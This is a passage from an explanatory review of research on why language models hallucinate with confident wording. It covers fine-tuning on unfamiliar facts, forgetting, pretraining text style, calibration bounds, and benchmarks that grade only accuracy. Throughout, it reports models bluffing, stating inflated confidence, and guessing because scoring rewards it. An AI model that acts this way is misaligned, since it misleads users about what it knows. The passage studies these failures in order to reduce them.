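Luo and colleagues then retrained each model from scratch, making one change at a time. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had small, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers as abstentions made all four models abstain more on unanswerable questions, and rewriting them to encourage answering made the models abstain less. The table shows the share of unanswerable test questions on which each model abstained, using whichever end of the ranking had the larger effect.

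| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten as abstentions | Selected examples rewritten as abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 63% |

A small part of the demonstrations can evidently change how often a model abstains, but the models did not become much better at judging when to abstain. The largest model abstained on more unanswerable questions but also wrongly declined more answerable ones. The share of its abstentions that were justified fell from 77% to 68%, and its overall accuracy at judging when to abstain stayed at 70%.

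Deleting overconfident answers didn't help, which counts against a simple version of the demonstration explanation, in which those particular answers taught the models to bluff. Deletion may have failed because the remaining 97.5% of the data still consisted largely of examples that answer the question. Rewriting, unlike deletion, adds demonstrations of abstention. If so, the bluffing comes more from a shortage of demonstrations that decline to answer than from a few bad demonstrations.

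These questions also differ from the ones in Schulman's argument. Nobody knows when AI will take over the world, and a model may be able to recognize from the wording alone that such a question has no known answer. The name of the Han Solo film is an ordinary fact, so a model would have reason to abstain only if it could detect that it hasn't learned the name.

### New facts and lost facts

Demonstrations with unfamiliar answers may also damage what a model already knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained Google's PaLM 2-S base model on short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They asked the base model each question many times, varying the example questions in the prompt, and counted a question as unfamiliar if the model never answered it correctly. By this test, 36% of the questions were unfamiliar.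 They then built training sets of equal size, with anywhere from none to all of the questions unfamiliar, and tested the trained models on other questions.

The more unfamiliar examples a model had learned, the more test questions it got wrong. A straight line fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 · F − 8.3 · U

F is the fraction of the training set made up of familiar examples the model has learned to answer correctly, and U is the same fraction for unfamiliar examples. If half the training set is familiar and half is unfamiliar, a model that has learned only the familiar half should score about 40.6%. Once it has also learned the unfamiliar half, its predicted score drops to 36.4%.

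Models learned unfamiliar examples much more slowly than familiar ones. Accuracy on held-back questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when a model had learned most of the familiar examples and few of the unfamiliar ones. At that point, removing the unfamiliar examples from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy, but with longer training they lowered it. When training stopped at the peak, a model trained only on unfamiliar examples still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions that the base model reliably knew, compared with 55.8% after 50 passes.

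Developers can therefore avoid most of this damage by stopping training early, though they may have reasons not to. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's SFT model for 16 passes. It began to overfit after one, but further training improved its reward model scores and human ratings. Rater preference may thus influence how thoroughly a model learns its demonstrations. However, the two datasets are so different that passes through them are not directly comparable.

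Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the unfamiliar answers with "I don't know", using the half-and-half training set.

| Training set, best stopping point | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar examples | 36% | 22% | 41% |

Wrong answers fell by more than half, while correct answers fell by seven percentage points. With longer training, the second model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer held steady at 61.8%, but the first model's accuracy fell to 38.8%.

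The harm from unfamiliar examples spread to other kinds of question. Learning unfamiliar answers about where places are could increase errors about who founded a company, although the slope was smaller, at −3.0 instead of −8.3. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general behavior of producing answers not grounded in its existing knowledge.

Their measurements do not establish that. The model trained on correct answers throughout never abstained, either at its peak or after 50 passes, so its tendency to answer could not have increased. It did give more wrong answers, including to questions it used to get right. Bluffing is an odd explanation for errors on those questions, because the model could already answer them without guessing.

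### Forgetting as a rival explanation

The first author of the earlier study also co-wrote *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a different reading. It argues that the model forgets old facts because storing new ones disturbs those it represents in a similar way.

The researchers first reproduced the effect in three newer models. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on well-known facts that were not in the training data peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unfamiliar facts. When they trained it on familiar facts alone, accuracy stayed near 96%.

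Next, Kaplan and colleagues invented places, assigned each to a real country and taught these facts to the model. Some places had names pieced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes like "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both sets trained the model to answer questions about places it had never encountered. They argue that if the model were learning to bluff, both sets should do similar damage to its knowledge of real places.

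After training on a million invented facts, the model's accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented places had names that resembled real ones, and by at most 4 points when they had random codes. The model learned all the invented facts in both cases. With 10,000 facts, the researchers also tried names in which they replaced one or two pieces with code fragments. The loss in accuracy grew steadily with the similarity between the base model's internal representations of the invented places and those of real cities.

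| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Full name-like places | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple model of memory explains why similarity should matter. Suppose the network stores each fact as a link between a vector k for the subject and a vector u for the answer, and scores possible answers by how strongly the subject's vector activates them. One training step on a new fact with subject j and answer a changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by

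change = η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average of the answer vectors weighted by the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets measure how closely two vectors align. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Milan in proportion to the overlap between Bergadena and Milan. After enough such updates, "Greece" scores higher than "Italy" for Milan. A random code overlaps less with Milan, so learning its country changes Milan's scores less.

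Kaplan and colleagues also prevented most of the loss by saving a copy of the model after one pass of training on familiar questions, then penalizing later versions for moving away from the copy's output probabilities. The loss shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as without the penalty. This method doesn't teach a model to abstain, which suggests that most of the lost accuracy had little to do with a habit of bluffing.

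This is strong evidence about one kind of error. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model got the same question right before fine-tuning. That definition probably excludes the PGGB question, and it excludes any fact the model never learned. Those are the cases that worried Gao and Schulman. Interference between facts also can't explain the results of Kang and colleagues, whose models either guessed or said "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions, depending on how the fine-tuning examples had answered such questions. Fine-tuning could easily produce both effects, making a model forget some facts and teaching it by imitation to answer confidently despite the gaps in its knowledge.

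The experiment with invented places does not entirely rule out learned bluffing, even for known facts. A model might treat strings like "Loc_fcfb46ee" as a separate category and learn to guess only about those. A habit of guessing might also spread to real cities more readily from invented places that resemble them, which would produce much the same table.

The model's wrong answers could help separate the two readings. If new facts interfere with old ones, wrong answers about Milan should lean toward the countries the model has just learned for places with similar names. If the model has learned to guess blindly, its wrong answers should follow the overall mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples, whatever the city is called. A researcher could assign most places with names like Milan to Greece, keep all countries equally common overall, and check whether wrong answers about Milan favor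 Greece.

Abstention is another test, if the model can already say "I don't know" before it learns the new facts. A model that has learned to bluff should abstain less on questions it could never answer, even if it keeps its old knowledge. Interference alone should make the model forget known facts, but not make it generally abstain less on other questions. Kaplan and colleagues' penalty would help separate the two because it protects known facts. If a model trained with the penalty kept those facts but stopped abstaining on obscure questions, forgetting could not be the reason.

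### Whether demonstrations do this in released assistants

In one of the first objections to Schulman's argument, a commenter on Goldberg's post pointed out that InstructGPT's SFT models hallucinated less than both the base models and the versions that went on to reinforcement learning. If demonstrations teach models to make things up, the SFT models should have done worse. But Ouyang and colleagues measured hallucination on tasks such as summarization, where the model is given the source text and an error means adding something that isn't in it. Goldberg's argument is explicitly about questions a model must answer from memory, so the comparison is little evidence for or against it, though other research finds that SFT can improve calibration.

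Forgetting looks milder in ordinary instruction data than in the trivia experiments. Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 Alpaca examples, in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on facts the model already knew rose from 82% to 87% over the first three passes, then fell to just under 80% by the fifth. The test had only 229 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

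Gekhman and colleagues also note that Meta took account of this line of research when it built Llama 3, by keeping the fine-tuning examples in line with what the models had learned in pretraining. After fine-tuning, preference tuning or RLVR could strengthen a habit of guessing or train it away. All the models in these experiments were far smaller than today's leading assistants, which know more, so there is less of a gap between their knowledge and that of the people who write their demonstrations. The gap may persist on specialist topics, where developers hire experts to write them.

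The experiments also provide little evidence about tone. Kang and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues used bare answers like "Hubbard County" as demonstrations, with no hedges or strengtheners, and recorded whether a model answered and whether it was right. Their results are good evidence about failure to abstain. None of the researchers tested whether a model also learns to write "certainly" or drop "I think" because its demonstrators did, though this is a natural extension of the argument.

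For most commercial assistants, outsiders cannot check how often the demonstrations go beyond the model's knowledge. Olmo 3's demonstrations are published, so researchers could run Gekhman and colleagues' test on a sample of them and count how many state facts that the base model never gets right.

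## The case that confidence comes from pretraining text

Pretraining is also imitation, so Gao's argument extends to it. Most sentences in the training text come from people who knew, or thought they knew, their subject. A model that reproduces such sentences may sound informed even before it is trained on any demonstrations.

People often confuse two claims within this explanation. The statistical claim, which has a mathematical proof, is that a calibrated base model must get some facts wrong because its training text mentions them too rarely. The stylistic claim is that written text consists mostly of flat statements, since people seldom write about things they don't know, and that models learn to write the same way. The evidence for the stylistic claim is patchy.

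### Why a calibrated model makes errors

Kalai and colleagues prove the statistical claim by relating two tasks, writing a valid output and recognizing one. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors, drawn at random from all the plausible errors. For each item, the question is "Is this output valid?" Any language model can serve as the test-taker. An item counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors, and as "invalid" otherwise. They then show that

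error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

The error rate is how often the model's own outputs are false, and V is the number of valid outputs. V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to outputs above the threshold and those outputs' share of the training text.

The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. Each error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates any error it wrongly classifies as valid with a probability of at least 1/E, twice that share. Valid statements below the threshold also have half the share of the test that they have of the training text. A calibrated model gives low-probability outputs about the same total probability as they have in the training text, but each valid one can have a probability of at most 1/E. Nearly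 all the rest of that total goes to errors.

Suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday. One date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so every date counts as invalid. That classification is correct for all the wrong dates but incorrect for the true date, which makes up half the test. The misclassification rate is therefore 50%, δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

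Suppose the model always answers "3 July" with complete certainty, and the true date is in autumn. The model is wrong every time, but δ rises to 1, so the bound falls to zero. The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate for a model that is overconfident in this way, only for models that spread their guesses over many answers.

Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining because a large δ would mean that a simple adjustment could still lower the training loss. The adjustment multiplies the probabilities of all outputs above the threshold by a common factor and rescales the rest to match. The rate at which this changes the loss is equal in size to δ, so if δ were large, training would probably have made the adjustment already. A small δ is a weak requirement, though, since a model that gave every possible text the same probability would meet it without having learned anything.

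### Facts that appear only once

A model cannot work out arbitrary facts such as birthdays from a pattern, and the singleton rate is enough to estimate its error rate on them. The singleton rate is the share of training items whose fact appears exactly once. If a text contains ten birthday statements, five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about two other people, its singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%.

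It is easy to misread this as a claim that models get the singletons themselves wrong. In the proof, a model may memorize every birthday it has seen even once. The singletons matter because they indicate how much is missing. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once is close to the chance that the next thing will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements are singletons, about 20% of further statements would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen, and it can only guess those. With at least 99% probability,

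error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training items and E is now the number of wrong answers to each question. For a calibrated model trained on 100 million birthday statements, 20% of them singletons, the bound is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0145 = 0.18. With only a million statements, the third term grows to about 0.12 and the guarantee shrinks to 8%. The rule that 20% singletons means errors on at least about 20% of birthdays is therefore a statement about very large datasets.

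The bound is also close to the best that a calibrated model can do. Kalai and colleagues prove this by constructing a model that memorizes every answer it has seen and guesses evenly on the rest. Its error rate roughly equals the singleton rate. But the result assumes that people ask about each fact as often as it appears in the training text, and that the text looks like ideal dialogues. They call this unrealistic and expect real error rates to be higher.

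In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the singleton rate. They also deliberately miscalibrated their models by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which halved the hallucination rate in some cases. This is consistent with the formula, which subtracts the miscalibration term δ.

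Country capitals fit the theory well, since they appear many times in the training text and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and papers fit less well. Authors and publishers mention the same work in many places, so the singleton rate should be low, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network may store titles poorly. Whatever the singleton rate, a model can also err because it is badly suited to a task, such as counting letters in words that it processes as tokens.

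### Errors, but not a confident tone

The theorem also covers training text that includes admissions of ignorance, so adding more of them does not necessarily stop a model from guessing. If a question is followed in the text by an answer 70% of the time and by "I don't know" the other 30%, a calibrated model that has never seen the answer will guess 70% of the time and abstain 30%. Imitating demonstrations produces the same kind of mixture, as the previous section showed.

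A base model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be miscalibrated, because the pretraining text usually gives an answer. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a well-aligned assistant should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Their theorem therefore explains how errors arise in base models, but it doesn't imply that assistants must make them. They explain separately why hallucination persists, attributing it to how developers grade models.

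The theorem also does not predict tone. It classifies outputs as correct answers, errors or abstentions, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out hedges such as "I would guess". A base model that introduced every guess with "This is only a guess" could get as many dates wrong as one that stated each date without qualification. The theorem does not predict high answer probabilities either. The calibrated model in the proof gives no unseen birthday a probability above 1/365, so it is not overconfident. Using this result to explain why assistants sound sure therefore requires a separate argument about style.

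### What written text teaches about certainty

The stylistic claim rests on the observation that people usually don't write about what they don't know. A biographer who can't find a birthday leaves it out, and a forum user who doesn't know an answer usually moves on to the next question. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model therefore learns "how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do". It adds that a model trained to continue text will not by default decline to continue.

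Counts of actual phrases support a more complicated picture. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, searched The Pile, a popular pretraining dataset. In its text from the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange, they found these frequencies per million words:

| Phrases | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty, such as "I'm sure" and "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
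| Uncertainty, such as "It could be" and "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

People who offered answers used the uncertain phrases about four times as often as the certain ones, so a model that copied them would not learn to say "I'm sure". But even the uncertain phrases occurred only about once in 2,300 words. The list of phrases was short and missed many hedges, though the counts are compatible with most sentences in answers being plain statements. The trust experiment in the rater section showed that plain statements are enough to make an assistant sound sure.

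The phrases also don't carry their literal meaning. In samples the researchers read, "I'm sure" appeared in questions like "I'm sure it's a simple error", where the writer admits to being stuck. In answers, "I think" was often a polite way to give instructions. The researchers also examined 100 uses of "100%", leaving out computer code. Writers negated it in 44 of them, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and expressed complete certainty in only 3. Such text would give a model little basis for learning to connect confident words with correct answers.

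The researchers asked trivia questions of a version of GPT-3 that had not been trained as an assistant, and they supplied the opening words of each answer. Averaged over four sets of questions, the model was right 47% of the time when the opening was a hedge and 40% when it was a confident phrase. On one set, answers that began "I'm 90% sure it's" were right 57% of the time. Confident phrases had therefore not become a sign of accuracy, though the experiment can't show when the model would have hedged by itself, because the researchers chose the openings.

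Percentages in The Pile cluster at round values, with spikes at 50%, 95% and 100%, partly because of phrases like "95% confidence interval" and "100% organic". Ulmer and colleagues found that the pattern varies with the kind of text. The number 100 is especially frequent in newspapers, often in quotations from people expressing absolute certainty, while 50 is more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. An assistant that answers "95%" when a user asks how sure it is may be reproducing these patterns.

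Ulmer and colleagues also compared the text with the answers of six commercial models. Words of certainty and doubt that were frequent in their datasets tended to be frequent in the answers, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. For percentages, the correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.47. These correlations at most suggest that the models learned their wording from pretraining text. The researchers could not check whether the companies had trained on those datasets, and any fluent writer of English would use common words more than rare ones. Strengtheners also outnumbered hedges in three of the four instruction datasets they examined, so the models could have learned their wording from demonstrations instead.

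A cleaner test uses models that have had no training after pretraining. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) put direct factual questions to GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI base model, and counted phrases like "I don't know" and "perhaps" in 30 answers to each question. These phrases appeared in 2.7% of answers on subjects that its training data covered and 4.7% on others, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet the model did distinguish the two kinds of subject internally, since its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, was two and a half times as high for invented history. A model trained on Classical Chinese used expressions of doubt more often on familiar subjects (8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%), apparently because its sources contain conventional expressions of doubt that it could reproduce only where it had learned them.

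This is the most direct support for the stylistic claim, since it involved no raters or demonstrations. But the test used only 10 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions for GPT-2, and the models are tiny compared with today's. A larger base model might learn to match how confident it sounds to how much it knows, because that would help it predict text by writers whose knowledge resembles its own.

### Tracing stated confidence to training documents

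In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) introduced TracVC, a method for finding which training documents influence a model when it states its confidence. They studied assistants whose training data is public, mainly three earlier models from the Olmo family. Each model answered a question and then gave the probability, between 0 and 1, that its answer was correct.

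For each case, the researchers searched the training data for two sets of ten documents. The content set shared words with the question and answer, and the confidence set shared words with the request for a probability and the number the model gave. They then estimated each document's influence by comparing gradients, the directions in which training would adjust the model. A document scored high if training on it would adjust the model in much the same direction as training on the exchange about confidence.

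Finally, they compared every content document with every confidence document, which makes 100 pairs per question, and computed

ratio = (pairs in which the content document scores higher) / (pairs in which the confidence document scores higher)

A ratio above 1 suggests that documents about the subject influence the stated number more than generic talk of confidence does, and a ratio below 1 suggests the reverse.

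| Model | Pretraining documents | Later training documents | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 |

Xia and colleagues conclude that OLMo2-13B may copy the language of certainty without grounding it in the subject. They suggest that larger models might be more sensitive to surface patterns, but one larger model is not enough to establish a trend. The differences are also smaller than they may look, since a ratio of 0.78 means the content document scored higher in about 44% of pairs, and a ratio of 1.42 means it scored higher in about 59%.

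The researchers urge caution about the scores. Influence estimates for single documents are noisy and sometimes predict poorly how the model would change if it were retrained without those documents, which is why the researchers report only totals. Their search matched words, so it could miss relevant documents that used different words and include irrelevant ones that contained "confidence". A document can also have both kinds of influence.

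In one check, they left the model's stated number out of the calculation, and the overall ratio for OLMo2-13B fell only from 0.78 to 0.75. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also raises a further doubt. If it makes so little difference whether the model said 0.6 or 0.95, the ratio may mostly reflect how the model processes the request for a probability, rather than why it gave a high one.

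SFT, preference tuning and RLVR changed the ratio but generally did not move it across 1, so Xia and colleagues think pretraining may determine which side a model falls on. However, the earliest versions they compared had already been through SFT, so the SFT demonstrations could have determined it instead.

### Confident errors without raters

Synthetic data allows a stricter experiment, because the researcher decides which facts the model can learn. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) invented people with unique names and six attributes each, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. They trained small language models from scratch on biographies of these people, and reworded the biographies many times so that a model had to learn the facts and not just the sentences.

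The models learned in three phases. They first learned how common each attribute value was overall. Their performance then plateaued at the best level achievable from these frequencies alone. In the third phase, they began to learn which individuals had which attributes.

As soon as that happened, they also began to make confident wrong predictions about people who were not in the training data. When asked to complete a stranger's birthplace, a model put too much probability on particular wrong places, when it should have fallen back on the overall frequencies, as it did in the earlier phases. It was still less confident about strangers than about people it had learned, so its confidence still gave some indication of what it didn't know.

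This result supports the pretraining explanation in a way that Kalai and colleagues' theorem cannot, because it concerns answer probability and the models were overconfident without any raters, demonstrations or grading. It may not fully apply to ordinary pretraining, because the invented population was fixed. Once a model had learned the names, it got little further practice with unfamiliar ones. Web text introduces new names all the time, and a model that was too sure about them would have a higher training loss.

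Chatbots built before preference tuning offer a more natural test. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) examined BlenderBot, which Facebook had trained on 1.5 billion examples from Reddit and then on sample dialogues, without a reward model or rater comparisons. People judged 29% of its answers to trivia questions to be confidently worded, and only 14% of those were correct. Asked which British athlete had won a medal at the 2010 Winter Olympics, it named the American swimmer Michael Phelps and added that he came from Birmingham, England.

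Preference tuning is not necessary for confident hallucinations. But BlenderBot also admitted ignorance or expressed doubt in about 70% of a sample of 3,793 answers. It was more often right when it sounded sure, at 14% of the time compared with about 5% overall. Part of that difference arises because some of its hedged replies didn't answer the question. Asked how many von Trapp children appear in *The Sound of Music*, for example, it expressed doubt and then wrongly credited the story to James Fenimore Cooper.

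BlenderBot's wording used far less information about whether its answers were correct than was available. Mielke and colleagues trained a second network to predict correctness from the chatbot's internal activations, and its predictions had a calibration error (ECE) of only 0.018. When they used these predictions to control the chatbot's tone, the share of confident answers that were correct rose from 14% to 39%, while the number of confident answers in the sample fell from 1,062 to 72. The predictor did nearly as well from the question alone, so it may have learned which kinds of question are hard rather than whether the chatbot had learned a particular fact.

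BlenderBot is less clear evidence that confidence comes from pretraining for several reasons. The sample dialogues were demonstrations, so they may have contributed to its confident manner. Mielke and colleagues tested this configuration because people had rated it the most engaging, so human preferences influenced the choice of model, though not its training. The model also had to write at least 20 tokens per reply, which ruled out a plain "I don't know".

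### How flat wording and calibrated probabilities can coexist

The main objection to the pretraining explanation is that base models' answer probabilities are often fairly well calibrated. If overconfidence came from the text, models should show it before any later training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) describes base models as "remarkably calibrated" about the meaning of their answers. Its test samples many answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and compares the size of the largest group with how often it is right. The paper attributes the result to the same link between low training loss and calibration that Kalai and colleagues use. It covers only four datasets and this one kind of calibration.

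The objection refutes the view that pretraining makes models overconfident in every sense, but not the claim that models learn confident wording from pretraining text. For example, if writers who mention an obscure person's birthday state it flatly 95% of the time and hedge 5% of the time, a base model that has never seen the birthday can learn those proportions without knowing the date. It will write a flat sentence 95% of the time while spreading its probability over 365 dates.

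Each date then gets a probability of about 0.3% and is right about 0.3% of the time, so the model is calibrated. Its share of unhedged sentences also matches the training text. But nearly all the unhedged sentences people wrote were true, while 364 out of 365 of the model's are false. The model reproduces the wording of people who knew the date, but spreads its answers across the year because it hasn't learned the date. The three different dates a model gave for Kalai's birthday fit this pattern.

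Pretraining encourages a model to hedge more about obscure people only if writers do. Those who write about an obscure person are often relatives, colleagues or local historians who know the facts and so have little reason to hedge.

The same gap appears when models state their confidence as a number. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their token probabilities on the same questions and found that, on some tasks, stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points higher. In the worst cases, models stated high confidence even though their accuracy was low and their probabilities were widely spread. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. It traces the inflated numbers to a small set of network components that respond little to whether the answer is correct. Adjusting just ten of them greatly improved calibration. All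 the models in that study had been through instruction training, so the components could come from pretraining, later training or both.

Pretraining can't fully explain even an assistant's confident wording, because the text contains both confident and hesitant writing. BlenderBot learned from Reddit conversations and expressed doubt in most of its answers. A model may hedge often when it continues a forum thread but will hardly hedge when it continues an encyclopedia entry. An assistant could have learned both styles in pretraining, in which case later training determines which one it uses.

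## The case that accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

Developers usually compare models by accuracy alone, like an exam that doesn't deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why hallucinations persist after pretraining. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that guesses when uncertain will outscore the one that answers "I don't know."

### When guessing pays

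Suppose a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, and the test deducts L points for an error. Abstaining scores 0, and answering scores on average

p − L · (1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Penalty L | Answer only above | Average score at p = 20% | At p = 60% | At p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
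| 3 | 75% | −2.20 | −0.60 | 0.20 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, even guessing a random birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that when a grader marks answers only right or wrong, abstaining is never the model's best response, whatever it believes about the answer. On a test with four options per question, a blind guess raises the expected score until the penalty for a wrong answer reaches a third of a point.

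A test can create the same incentive by giving credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error earns 0, a credit of L/(1 + L) for abstaining leads to the same choices as a penalty of L for errors. For example, a penalty of 3 is equivalent to 75% credit for "I don't know".

Accuracy-only grading mainly explains why a model would answer instead of abstaining, not why it would sound sure. A program that compares the final answer with a reference gives "Greece" and "possibly Greece" the same point. Such grading would also discourage hedges if the grader were a language model that marks them down, as many of the judges in the rater section did.

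### How common this grading is

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025, including multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics and repairs to real software. Nine gave essentially no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help solve the problem and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain hallucinations, so even on WildBench an honest "I don't know" could score below an invented answer.

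Mistakes in answer keys add to the problem. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. On those questions, a model gets a point for repeating the key's mistake but nothing for declining to answer.

Tests of two OpenAI models show how much an accuracy score can leave out. Kalai and colleagues ran o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They then repeated the test, this time telling the models to make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

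| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini despite making nearly four times as many errors. When both models are told that wrong answers carry no penalty, GPT-5-mini has the higher accuracy. It answered an additional 62% or so of the questions, but its correct answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points, so roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was right. It had therefore mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

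The comparison does not show that accuracy scores made o4-mini guess, since the two models differ in many ways. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini although its accuracy on SimpleQA was slightly lower than o4-mini's, so it cannot have based the release decision on that score.

### Stating the penalty in the question

When the penalty for errors is not stated, a model has to estimate it. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which state in each test question how errors and abstentions will be scored. Like a student, the model can then guess when errors aren't penalized and hold back when they are.

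They tested the idea on SimpleQA with four leading models in February 2026. They added a consistency check to each model. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows the average score per question with and without this check.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy, no rubric | Open rubric, penalty of 1 |
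|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Without a rubric, the check reduced Gemini's wrong answers from about 28% of all questions to 9%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check because it lowered accuracy by ten percentage points. With a stated penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the check improved every model's score.

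The penalty matters more here than the announcement. When the researchers deducted a point for errors without telling the models, the consistency check still raised all four scores, including Gemini's from 0.43 to 0.52. Announcing the penalty also gives a model a chance to adjust. Without the consistency check, GPT-5 scored 0.05 under the hidden penalty and 0.18 under the stated one.

Kalai and colleagues also report small gains from the check under an open rubric with no penalty, but in that case the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. Those gains are therefore not evidence that abstention and accuracy can rise together.

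At the higher stated penalties, 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check. They would have done better by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. The difficulty of the questions doesn't excuse the negative scores, because the models were free to abstain. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although the instructions had told it to answer only if it was more than 75% confident. At a penalty of 9, both figures are 90%.

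If models guessed only because they expected accuracy-only grading, telling them about a penalty should have stopped them. In all cases but one, they abstained more as the penalty rose. But they did not abstain enough. They may have overestimated their chances of being right, which would need a separate explanation, or earlier training on accuracy may have left a habit of answering that an instruction can only partly override. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

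Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar shortfall in *I-CALM*. In their prompt, they offered 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for "I don't know". They also asked for a confidence score and listed principles such as truthfulness and humility. On questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the time, compared with 97% under a plain prompt. The share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. The payoff for abstaining had the strongest effect of the prompt's three parts. Under this scoring, answering is better than abstaining only above 70% confidence, but only about 64% of GPT-5 mini's answers were right.

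Even vague wording in a prompt can make a model more or less cautious. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) tested one open model in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* and found that prompts praising caution reduced confident errors, while prompts praising competence made answers shorter and riskier.

The ranking of models also depends on the size of the penalty. Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. With a penalty of 1, o1-preview ranked first. With a penalty of 2, it fell to fifth and Claude 3 Sonnet ranked first, having answered only 5.7% of the questions correctly but left 75% unanswered. Always abstaining would have scored higher than every model under both penalties. Ravikumar proposes publishing scores for a range of penalties, so that readers can see how large the penalty must be before a given model does worse than always abstaining.

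### How grades could affect a model

OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". But they can influence which model a developer releases, and the same kind of score can shape a model directly when used as a training reward.

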